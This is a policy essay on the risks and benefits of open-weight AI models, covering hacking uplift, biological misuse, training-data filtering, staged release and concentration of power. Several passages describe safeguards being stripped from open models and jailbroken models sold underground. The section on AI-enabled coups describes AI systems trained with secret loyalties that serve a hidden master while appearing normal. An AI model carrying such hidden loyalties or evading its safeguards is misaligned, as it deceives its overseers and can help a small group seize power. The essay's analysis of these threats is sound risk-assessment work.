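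The NCSC had predicted something close to this. In an earlier assessment of the period to 2027, it expected AI to increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques, and thought capable open models would probably make intrusions easier for less skilled groups.

The rise began soon after GLM-5.3's release, but we can't tell from the timing how much of it came from open models and how much from resold access. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) had already described underground markets for AI hacking services and for jailbroken models, whose safeguards someone has bypassed. Some criminals evidently get around the restrictions on closed models. But a company that discovers resold access can cancel the account. It can't do that to someone running an open model.

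Familiar attacks can also do more damage when they take less labour. A criminal who needs a tenth of the labour per victim can target people and small firms that weren't worth the effort before. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects fine-tuned open models to run long confidence scams in convincing everyday language, with very little human supervision.

### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

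According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued at the launch that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams. It also criticised Anthropic for restricting access to Mythos. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders, but they disagree with Z.ai about the safeguards, which they think are so weak that the release significantly increased what malicious people can do.

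Defenders have an advantage in software. Attackers and defenders search the same code, and once the maintainers repair a flaw, no attacker can use it. Participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving defenders access to Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Mythos Preview is a closed model, so defenders can benefit from AI without open weights, but the program reached only the organisations Anthropic had chosen.

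Joshua Saxe, who led AI security work at Meta and has since co-founded a security company, told ChinaTalk that AI has so far favoured defenders, partly because it helps them fix bugs in large numbers. Saxe also expects governments to turn open models such as GLM and Kimi into powerful cyber weapons through further training, and thinks policy should move beyond denying attackers access to the best models. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance seems to hold a similar view. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a June warning from its cybersecurity agencies as an admission that nobody can now limit these abilities to well-meaning users.

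The defenders' advantage is smaller in practice because a fix only helps once people install it. jyn.dev argues that AI can now find and fix flaws faster than any human, and that the hard part is getting the fixes onto everyone's machines. An attacker can also study a published fix to learn about the flaw, then look for machines that still have it. Well-maintained software could therefore become safer while hospitals, factories and towns with old equipment become easier targets.

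The case for open models in cybersecurity is fairly good over the long run but much weaker over the next few years. Open models give small defenders tools they would otherwise lack, but attackers get the same tools before most of the old security flaws are gone.

### Biology

A biological attack could do far more damage than most cyberattacks, but there is less direct evidence on how much AI would help someone carry one out. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), states that AI has surpassed PhD-level experts on some tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical misuse. It adds that developers are distributing such models with safeguards that people can consistently get around.

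Researchers have tested both whether open models will answer dangerous requests and how much help they can give. CAISI found in July that GLM-5.2 was relatively weak at blocking sensitive biology questions, and that users who host the model themselves can circumvent its safeguards. A model that answers a sensitive question may still be of little use to an attacker, so researchers also need to know how capable it is after someone has tried to make it as dangerous as possible.

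*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss before its release to see how harmful it could become. The model was trained on biological threat tasks and allowed to browse the web. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which was below the company's threshold for high risk, though it might have added a little to what other open models could do. Current open models are much more capable than gpt-oss, so the result is more useful as an example of how to test a model than as a measure of today's risk.

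The main reason for doubt is that a lack of knowledge may not be what stops attackers, who also need materials, equipment and practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses. One group could use AI and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could have been due to chance.

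This trial is better evidence about novices than any written test, because it measured what they could do in a laboratory. It doesn't rule out a moderate benefit from AI, though, and the models date from mid-2025. Better models may coach people through practical work more successfully, and people with laboratory training may gain more than novices. Transformer wrote in February that it is hard to identify the barriers to biological attacks, and even harder to know whether AI is reducing them.

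One barrier to misuse may be social. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Schneier observes that many virus researchers know how to make a biological weapon but almost none would, because their long training also teaches a moral code. If an AI could replace the training, people without that code would gain the ability. Schneier expects guardrails to fail in the long term as small open models spread.

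Amodei's argument that attack may be quick while defence takes years applies most clearly to biological weapons. In his July statement on Anthropic's website, he worried that people might make pandemic weapons with "widely available materials". To show how long defence takes, he cited Operation Warp Speed, the American program that developed and distributed Covid-19 vaccines. It was extraordinarily fast for medicine, but the disease still killed a great many people before most of the world had a vaccine.

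The disagreement is largely about the words "widely available materials". Publishing a knowledgeable model changes little if materials and skill remain scarce. But if a model can make up for the missing skill and the materials are easy to get, Amodei is right that defenders can't keep up, even with the same model. AI can help design a vaccine quickly, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of others, whereas a software update can reach most users overnight.

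Evidence that AI helps attackers is weaker in biology than in hacking, but the case for caution at a given level of AI capability is stronger. Governments can also control access to the materials needed for a biological attack. The Singapore Consensus recommends worldwide screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would work against attackers whether they use open or closed models.

### Safeguards meant to last

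If an open developer can't rely on filters or refusals, it can try to publish a model that never had the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They searched the training text for terms linked to biological threats, then used a classifier, a small model trained to sort documents, to decide which flagged documents to remove. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text.

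The filtered models knew much less about topics used as proxies for dangerous biology, and performed about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, over as many as 10,000 training steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models whose developers had added protection only after the main training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

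The study also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information from its prompt or a search tool. Many models now work as agents that search the web, so filtering protects less than it would if they answered only from memory. Casper and colleagues add that the filter removed many harmless documents, which could make a model less useful to biologists.

It is also unclear how well the method works on large models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the study. Casper and colleagues cite the gpt-oss work by Wallace and colleagues as a case where one form of filtering failed. They suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal, but developers rarely publish how much they removed. A developer may also discover only after an expensive training run that its filter failed, and then have to start again.

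Filtering training data seems to work best when it targets whole fields of science. According to Casper and colleagues, it has done less to build lasting protection against toxic language or to make refusals hold. How to filter for hacking is unsolved because attack and defence require many of the same skills. For example, a model must be able to recognise a security flaw to repair it. Filtering therefore looks more useful for biology, where defence is slow, than for hacking, where open models are already causing concern.

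Modular training is meant to avoid some of these losses. The developer steers dangerous knowledge into a separate part of the model during training, then removes that part before publication, and can keep the complete version for vetted users. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on Wikipedia, confined much of its biology knowledge to certain weights, and deleted those weights. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after a common method for making a finished model "unlearn" something. Their method also worked better than plain data filtering when some documents were mislabeled.

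Anthropic has since worked with the AI company AE Studio on modular training, in the 2026 research that Amodei mentioned in his July statement. The hard part will be showing that dangerous skills stay separate in a very large model, where they may depend on knowledge spread throughout the network.

The Singapore Consensus ranks careful selection of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after a model's release. A government with money and expertise could still probably train the model on the knowledge that was left out. Such safeguards are more useful against individuals and small groups, but only if the developers of the strongest open models adopt them.

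### The adaptation buffer

Open models lag behind the most advanced ones, which gives society some time to prepare for each new ability before everyone has it. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, called this period the "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). The first developer to reach a dangerous ability usually needs a lot of money and computing power, but others can later reach it more cheaply. Toner therefore doubts that restrictions can keep an ability scarce for long, and wants governments to use the buffer to strengthen defences.

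The buffer for automated hacking lasted less than five months, from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 to Z.ai's publication of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. Defenders used those months through Project Glasswing. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners had access, but this gave defenders very little extra time. AISI had warned in July, in a passage quoted in the comments on Import AI, that defenders had "a short window to prepare".

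Five months is long enough to fix a browser and get the update to most of its users, but not to replace the software in a power station. It is far too short to build factories that can produce vaccines for a new disease.

Several things shorten the buffer. Open developers can catch up faster by distilling closed models, and thieves could end the wait by stealing the weights. Criminals who buy resold access don't have to wait for an open model. Better training methods or tools can also give a published model an ability it lacked when its developer tested it. If a laboratory keeps a new ability secret for three months, outside defenders lose three months of preparation, even though rivals may already be working towards the same ability.

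The buffer also leaves defenders less prepared if AI advances faster, because they face a larger jump in ability within the same number of months. AI may speed up their work too, particularly fixing software, but it can do less to speed up clinical trials or the replacement of old machines. Work on those slower defences has to start before any model has the dangerous ability.

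## Whether open weights prevent concentration of power

Many people accept that open models will help some criminals but want them anyway, because they worry more about what a few companies or officials could do with AI that nobody else has. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. In a 2015 interview that Bostrom quotes, Musk said the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group could have "AI superpower".

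Concentration of power can mean several things, and open weights affect them differently. A few companies may dominate the AI market. Governments, businesses and individuals may come to depend on suppliers who can raise prices, change the terms or cut them off. Or a small group may use AI to seize control of a country. Open weights reduce dependence a lot and market dominance somewhat. They probably do little to stop people who control a much stronger unreleased model from seizing power, and in some cases they could make a seizure easier.

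### Market dominance

Open weights increase competition mainly among companies that sell products built on models. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* gives the example of harnesses, the software that adapts a model to a particular task. Claude Code is a harness that turns Anthropic's models into a programming tool. A company will build only a limited number of harnesses for its own closed model, while anyone can build and sell one for an open model. Outsiders build products on closed models too, but the developer sets the price they pay and can launch a rival product at any time.

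The British foreign-policy institute Chatham House observed in 2024 that AI customers mostly pay one of several providers and, indirectly, even fewer cloud companies. Open weights reduce dependence on the cloud companies less than on the AI providers, because a business that runs an open model on rented chips often rents them from those same cloud companies.

Open weights don't make it much easier to train a frontier model. In *Competition innovation research* (2024), NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, judged that open weights were unlikely to substantially change the industry for advanced models because computing power was too scarce. Meta expected to have 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of that year, while leading universities had hundreds.

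The evidence since then supports both points. Open models seem to push prices down. In May 2024 DeepSeek offered its open V2 model so cheaply that Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97% the same month. But these savings apply to work that a somewhat weaker model can do well enough.

Market shares have moved the other way. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that open models' share of the business market for language models fell from 19% in 2024 to 11% in 2025, the year DeepSeek-R1 came out. It put Anthropic's share of business spending at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the percentage shares:

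40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770

American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and Menlo's figures predate the strongest open models. Spending surveys also tend to understate the use of open models, since a company that runs one on its own machines pays no AI developer. Downloads suggest much wider use. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, reports that in July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

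The leading companies kept growing in 2026 even though open models were close behind. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo recorded in July, puts OpenAI's revenue growth at about threefold a year, and Anthropic's was faster. Many customers evidently pay a good deal for models that are a few months ahead of the open ones. Open models may still have kept prices down, an effect that market shares don't measure.

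### Dependence on suppliers

The case for open weights is stronger here. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that open weights are the only way an AI can truly be its user's property. He thinks this ownership could decide whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs" if most work comes to depend on AI, though he says there may be other ways to stay free.

Owning a copy also protects privacy. In the discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique of a plan described below, the critic argues that private models, like strong encryption, might benefit even people who never use them. If enough people use private AI, a government can't treat its use as a sign of guilt, and anyone who later has reason to fear surveillance can switch to it.

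Open weights can give small communities AI tools that a large company may see no profit in providing. Chatham House describes how Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation, uses open-source technology to build AI that preserves Māori language and knowledge under its own control. More than 1,000 researchers helped build BLOOM, an open model that worked in 46 languages in 2022.

Open weights appeal to governments mainly because nobody can switch off a model they have already downloaded. Foreign users had no say when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. But a country also needs chips and data centres to run a model. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* predicts that power will concentrate among model developers, chip suppliers and data-centre owners, and describes this as a particular threat to the European Union's sovereignty. Europe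 has only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. Open weights reduce its dependence on foreign developers but not on foreign chipmakers.

Open weights reduce dependence on developers but don't end it, because a downloaded model goes out of date. Someone has to publish the next one, and Meta's changes of policy show how quickly a supplier of open models can reconsider. If the supply stops, a country that relies on Chinese or American open models can keep using the ones it has while it looks for an alternative. That is much better than losing access overnight, but the country still depends on foreign companies for new models.

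Countries that supply open models also gain influence. *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics*, published by the investor-run site State of AI, argues that a successful open model attracts developers, shapes technical standards and makes other countries more likely to adopt the rest of the supplier's technology. This influence is weaker than control over an API, because users can keep and modify their copies.

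### Bostrom's account of who gains

Bostrom's political problem is how to get whoever advanced AI empowers to serve the common good. Openness about science and code might help, because it would make one developer less likely to monopolise the benefits. But Bostrom did not think openness would empower everyone equally. Who gains depends on whether hardware or ideas are limiting progress.

If hardware is the bottleneck and every developer has the same algorithms, those with the most computing power do best. Computing power is for sale, many countries have some, and governments can control it to a degree, so influence over advanced AI would roughly follow existing wealth and political power. This is a reason to favour openness for anyone who would rather see AI shared among existing governments, elites and ordinary people, in proportion to the power they already have, than held by whichever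 laboratory has a lucky breakthrough. But it would largely preserve the current distribution of power, which is far from Musk's hope that everyone would have AI powers.

Now suppose the world already has enough chips, and one last idea would set off very rapid progress. Openness then helps small groups. Bostrom illustrates this in a footnote with a model in which building the AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any particular idea at an average rate of *r* per year. A lone researcher who works for *y* years finds a given idea with probability

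*p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*)

A group of *n* researchers who share their ideas finds it with probability

*q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*)

Success takes all *k* ideas, so the lone researcher succeeds with probability *pᵏ* and the group with probability *qᵏ*. The group's advantage is

(*q*/*p*)*ᵏ*

Bostrom gives no numbers. The table uses a group of ten and *ry* = 0.1, which gives a lone researcher slightly less than a 10% chance of finding any one idea.

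| Ideas still needed | Lone researcher's chance | Group's chance | Group's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 times |
| 2 | 0.9% | 40% | 44 times |
| 5 | about 1 in 128,000 | 10% | about 12,900 times |

Secrecy favours large groups, because each group has to find all the ideas itself. If researchers publish four of the five ideas, everyone needs only one more, and the large group's advantage falls from about 12,900 times to 6.6 times, which is less than its tenfold advantage in numbers. Ten people working separately would then have the same chance as the group, 63%, that at least one of them found the last idea. If all five ideas were secret, the chance that any of the ten found them all alone would be below 0.01%.

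Bostrom calls the model "too simple to be realistic" but doesn't explain why. The model assumes that every researcher is equally likely to find every idea and that people in a group never hinder one another. It also leaves out the computing power needed to test an idea, which is a serious omission for modern AI.

Hardware currently looks like the tighter constraint, since the release of DeepSeek-R1 produced no new frontier laboratory. That could change if researchers discover an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. One reader commenting on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* expects them to, while another thinks about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing. If such an algorithm exists, publishing the ideas that lead to it could give enormous power to whoever finds the last idea needed.

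Published weights lower *k* only if the developer also explains its methods, as DeepSeek partly did.

Once AI systems can do research themselves, open weights could give every group the same researcher, but the size of a group, *n*, would then depend mostly on how many copies of the model it could run. At 35 H100 chips per copy of Kimi K3, a company with 350,000 chips could run 10,000 copies, and a university with 350 could run ten. The owners of the most hardware would therefore have an advantage even in a race for ideas.

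Bostrom also doubts that spreading power widely is always good. Openness makes a "singleton" less likely, which is a world where one decision-making body at the top can solve global coordination problems. A singleton could be a tyranny, but it could also reflect the wishes of many people. Without one, a technology that makes destruction easy and defence difficult might be fatal, because one of the many people who have it will eventually use it. Bostrom thinks it may be easier to agree on safeguards if fewer parties have advanced AI at first.

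### Seizing political control

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, is the most detailed study of how a small group could use AI to take over. It starts from the premise that people seizing power normally need soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the state, so they can be stopped if enough soldiers and officials refuse. If AI can do those jobs, refusing no longer stops a takeover.

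Davidson and colleagues identify three conditions that make such a takeover more likely:

- **Singular loyalty.** A head of state or company chief replaces people with AI systems that obey one person and won't refuse illegal orders.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone trains AI systems to serve a hidden master while they appear to work normally. The systems could then spread through a government or army, and might even pass the loyalty on to the AI they help to build.
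- **Exclusive access.** A few people have the best AI to themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons or attack computer systems while everyone else relies on weaker models.

Any of these could contribute to several kinds of takeover. In a military coup, the plotters take control of automated forces through their official authority, a hidden loyalty or hacking. A company or a group of officials could instead use AI to build its own robots and weapons until it could defeat the existing army. An elected leader could also gradually dismantle courts, elections and other limits on power, using AI to do the work that officials would have refused.

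Open weights help most against the risk that one group has exclusive access to powerful AI, but only when the best open model is close to the best model overall. A group planning a coup would use the strongest model it had, released or not, and open models are months behind the laboratories' internal ones. At the current pace of AI progress, a lead of months may not be decisive, but it could be if AI research accelerates as sharply as the AI Futures Project has forecast.

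Open weights also let outsiders search a model for secret loyalties, though auditors still miss many planted behaviours. Outsiders can't search the closed model that an army or ministry uses.

Open weights may do harm by making singular loyalty easier to achieve. A government that wants AI to identify protesters or command drones without objection has to persuade a closed developer to supply it, and the developer's staff might refuse or alert the public. With an open model, a small team can remove the model's refusals. A closed developer is a weak safeguard if its chief executive is part of the plot, but it is still one more group whose cooperation the government needs.

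Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers share powerful capabilities with several independent parties so that no small group has exclusive access. Developers can do this without making weights public. A legislature, a court or a rival agency could use the same closed model as the executive, as long as the executive couldn't cut off their access.

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. Hadshar thinks elections, laws and strikes might formally survive but stop constraining an elite that no longer needed other people's labour. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo worries that one to three companies could do most of the world's work with AI whose values they had chosen in private. He thinks slight biases in their chatbots might swing elections unnoticed, and governments would have less reason to care about citizens who had become "just mouths to feed". Open models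 give voters another source of advice and researchers something to compare the chatbots with, but they don't restore the bargaining power of workers whom a company has replaced with thousands of copies of an AI.

### What authoritarian governments gain

In 2016 Bostrom noted that facial recognition, analysis of people's opinions and searches through large amounts of data could help oppressive governments target dissidents. Open models make such tools cheaper, and no developer can see how a government uses them. Licences do little to prevent misuse. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had adapted one of Meta's Llama models into a tool for military intelligence, although Meta's terms banned military use.

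China has strong developers of its own, so it would have capable AI even if nobody published weights. Open weights matter more to a poorer dictatorship that can't train a good model and would otherwise have to buy access from a company that could refuse.

Opponents of a surveillance state can download the same model the government uses and run it where the secret police can't read their questions. But the state has more chips, cameras and records, so it gets more use out of the model.

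### Other remedies

Most concerns about seizure of power involve models that outsiders can't see, so the most direct remedies apply inside the laboratories. Davidson and colleagues want developers to disclose what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and to have the models audited for secret loyalties. They also want rules and security that bind a company's own leaders, so that no executive can secretly retrain a model or use one without safeguards. Kokotajlo earlier proposed letting thousands of outside researchers use internal models, which would let more people see what those models do.

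Disclosure and internal checks can fail if the government itself is seizing power or protects a company that is doing so. Davidson and colleagues therefore also want legislatures and other parts of government to have the expertise to oversee AI projects. They advise against merging the leading projects into one unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

Antitrust law is better suited than open weights to dealing with market dominance. Chatham House argues that decentralising AI should be a policy goal "comparable to anti-trust efforts". Competition authorities can block mergers and exclusive deals between AI developers and cloud companies whether or not anyone publishes weights. Breaking up a leading laboratory would be riskier, because it could produce two companies racing each other, with a few people still controlling each one.

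Open weights don't relieve the shortage of computing power, which public computing resources would address. Chatham House considers public research institutes and supercomputing centres among the few organisations that could compete with the largest AI companies. It lists proposals from 2023 and 2024, including a British plan for a publicly owned "BritGPT" and an American research resource that would give academics computing power and data. Konwinski proposes a larger research commons. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* suggests a partnership for countries that can't afford this alone, and cites CERN and Airbus as precedents.

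Public AI projects could reduce a country's dependence on foreign companies even if the public models were slightly behind. They would need far more money than most public research gets, since a few thousand chips are enough to study frontier models but not to train one. Public ownership also gives a government access to AI that no outside company can withhold, so these projects need the same checks against misuse by insiders that private laboratories need.

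### Plan A

The AI Futures Project combines several of these remedies in "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario it published in 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The United States and China agree to prevent AI from rapidly improving itself, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. As Kokotajlo explains to 80,000 Hours, the plan has four principles:

1. Buy time by banning very rapid progress through automated AI research.
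2. Make almost all frontier AI research public.
3. Let companies in several countries catch up with the leaders.
4. Make the progress reversible, so that neither side gains by breaking the agreement and racing ahead.

To meet the fourth principle, each country could hold a switch that destroys chips the other has added since the deal. Or they could build new data centres in third countries, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare and inspect.

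Plan A would share the ideas behind AI but not the weights. *AI 2040 transparency plan* recommends letting the public see nearly all the code, experiments and training runs while keeping the weights inside secure data centres. Anyone could pay to run experiments there, even on a model still in training. A research centre could send out only about one megabyte of data per second, and everyone could see what it sent. At that rate, copying a model the size of Kimi K3 would use the centre's entire allowance for 32 days.

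The AI Futures Project expects this to discourage racing as well as spread power, because a company gains little from an advance that its competitors see immediately. The project roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under this arrangement, compared with 47% if inspectors published edited reports and 14% if researchers had to stay inside the secure sites. It accepts the greater leakage because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects, and thinks public scrutiny would improve regulation.

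Plan A agrees with advocates of openness that it is dangerous for a few companies to control AI, but it bans further advanced open-weight models. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that people would have to run nearly all advanced AI on computers that governments can monitor. It says the plan reserves only 100,000 H100-equivalent chips worldwide for AI services that guarantee not to keep users' data, compared with 100 billion for services that keep it. A Plan A author replied that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban and with much more private use. When asked, an author also conceded that terrorists would probably use open models to engineer pandemics eventually, but hoped that defences built in the early 2030s would prevent the worst outcomes.

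Another objection in the critique is that the deal gives the parties no way to settle disputes short of destroying each other's chips. A commenter goes further, arguing that governments able to carry out Plan A would always prefer a version in which they kept the power for themselves. A Plan A author replied that power can be more or less concentrated, and that several governments, some of them democratic, would be far less dangerous than a single dictator. That comparison seems right, but it gives the governments no reason to choose the less dangerous version.

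*AI 2040* puts the chance of something like its plan happening at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks the plan would still carry about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. The plan's transparency could also undermine its ban on open weights because, as a commenter on *AI 2040* points out, newly published techniques might make existing open models dangerously capable.

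## Weighing release, delay and controlled access

A developer has to decide what to do with a finished model's weights before anyone knows how much good or harm they will do. Developers and regulators mostly decide one model at a time, usually starting from marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do.

### Marginal risk as a decision rule

The rule took shape in 2024. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, noticed that people arguing about open models were often answering different questions. One side would show that a model gave accurate information about dangerous viruses, and the other would reply that the same information was on the internet. The paper proposed six steps for assessing any kind of misuse:

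1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the defences that exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They also applied the steps to two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated tools that find software flaws, partly because defenders use such tools too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person. Their judgement about the software tools assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved,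 and GLM-5.3 has made that assumption much more doubtful.

The paper does not present the six steps as a complete rule for release. The steps give no way to weigh benefits against harms, leave out the downsides of withholding a model, and can't cover risks that nobody has thought of.

In July 2024 the US agency NTIA also based its advice on marginal risk. It counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, from other technologies, and from open weights already in circulation. It recommended that the government monitor open-weight models without restricting those then available, and keep the option of restricting later ones. By January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right measure.

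OpenAI applied the rule when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. On a test of practical biology knowledge, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). But open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than what people already had, and published it.

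Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this standard keeps shifting and that OpenAI applied it without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small additions to risk accumulate. NTIA's third condition builds this problem into the definition, though the agency warned that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to publish another.

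Comparing an open model with a closed one is misleading unless testers account for the closed model's safeguards. The two may perform equally well in a laboratory test, yet the open model may help attackers much more, because the closed model refuses their requests or its developer bans them. Kapoor and colleagues wanted assessors to check how well those safeguards work instead of assuming that closed models are safe.

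The expected date of the next release matters too. If a release adds *h* units of harm a month, and an equally capable model would become public anyway after *τ* months, the marginal harm is roughly

*h* × *τ*

Suppose ten developers finish similar models at the same time, and each expects another to publish within a month. Each therefore counts only one extra month of harm from its own release and goes ahead. If all ten had held back, the harm might not have started for a year, so their assessments may have left out eleven months of it.

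A comparison at release can also miss what later training will add. For example, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from further training. The ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3, and Z.ai admits in its model card that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another well-equipped group could in principle have trained them in a similar way.

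### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI published a framework (Tse et al.) that tries to adapt risk thresholds to open weights. Its thresholds come from an earlier framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, such as serious help with a biological attack, and a yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards. Developers consider four dimensions to decide where a model stands relative to these lines.

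| Dimension | What the developer asks | What open release changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployment environment | Where will people run the model, and who oversees them? | Anyone can run it anywhere, out of the developer's sight |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm? | Every kind of attacker gets the model at once |
| Enabling capability | What can the model do that makes the harm possible? | Further training by others can add to it |
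| Societal resilience | How much harm can society prevent or absorb? | Defenders get the model too |

A model crosses a threshold when the first three dimensions together outpace the fourth, resilience. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable a few years later, once DNA suppliers screen their orders and hospitals have replaced their old software. But published weights reach every country at once, so a developer should probably judge resilience by the less prepared countries.

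Tse and colleagues set lower thresholds for open models because a closed service can reduce some of the danger. The developer of a closed model can assess it with the filters and monitoring that customers will encounter. The developer of an open model has to assess the most that a skilled, well-funded outsider could get out of the weights. One professional team can also strip the safeguards and upload a version that anyone, however unskilled, can run. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards adds more dangerous ability in larger models. If so, the thresholds for open and closed models should move further apart as models improve.

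The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish the weights of a green-zone model only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both for the original and for versions that others might maliciously alter. The developer suspends the release of a red-zone model. If a model is found to be in the red zone after publication, only outside measures remain, such as action by the sites that host it.

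Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone, which covers models near a risk threshold, because only a closed developer can manage such a model with identity checks and filters. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend staged release, access for vetted researchers, or a hosted service while the developer evaluates whether to publish. They want wider margins of uncertainty around any estimate that depends on safeguards lasting. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Developers should also repeat the relevant tests whenever the training, tools or form of release changes, and check periodically whether several acceptable releases have added up to an unacceptable risk.

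This rule is better than only comparing a model with the last release, because it counts altered copies and accumulated risk. But Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement and don't set a threshold for each dimension, which leaves the developer a lot of discretion. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3 before the framework came out, and altered copies that rarely refused requests were online within days. A developer applying the green-zone rule strictly would have had to judge such copies acceptable too before releasing the model.

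### Options between release and secrecy

A developer can delay releasing a model's weights and sell access in the meantime. Z.ai promised a two-week delay for GLM-5.3, but the delay lasted 11 days, until 25 August, according to *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* by the Italian technology firm noze (2026). NTIA quoted an estimate that substantial research on a model's effects on society takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

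Staged release adds conditions to the delay. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to begin with closed or limited access and to publish weights only after a sufficient period without substantial harm. Axios reported that while only Z.ai's security partners had GLM-5.3, the company offered to scan the code of open-source projects for bugs, so maintainers could get some of the defensive benefit without having the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models.

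A period without incidents on a hosted service is weaker evidence that release is safe than it seems, because the service had safeguards that will not be in place after release. Testers learn more if they have the weights, but then someone may leak them. Meta tried to restrict access to its first Llama model in 2023, but the weights soon spread widely online.

A conditional licence lets everyone download the weights but restricts what they may do with them. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 is close to the permissive MIT licence but adds one clause, which *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) quotes in full. If a company sells access to the model or fine-tuning as a service, and it and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion over 12 consecutive months, it must pass Z.ai's security review before any commercial use. Z.ai decides the scope and method of the review, within reason.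 noze explains that the clause doesn't cover companies that build the model into a particular product or only pass requests to another host. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has the plain MIT licence, and by 2 September people had downloaded it 441,000 times, compared with 94,000 for the full model.

The condition applies to a handful of very large cloud companies. It might lead them to monitor customers more carefully, but it doesn't cover a small hosting company or a criminal with rented chips. Commercial motives probably explain much of the recent tightening of licences. Moonshot requires a commercial agreement from companies that offer Kimi K3 as a service, and MiniMax requires one above a revenue threshold, though MiniMax also prohibits some uses. Licences can influence identifiable businesses with assets, but they have little effect on anyone else. Chinese military researchers, for example,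 used Llama against Meta's terms.

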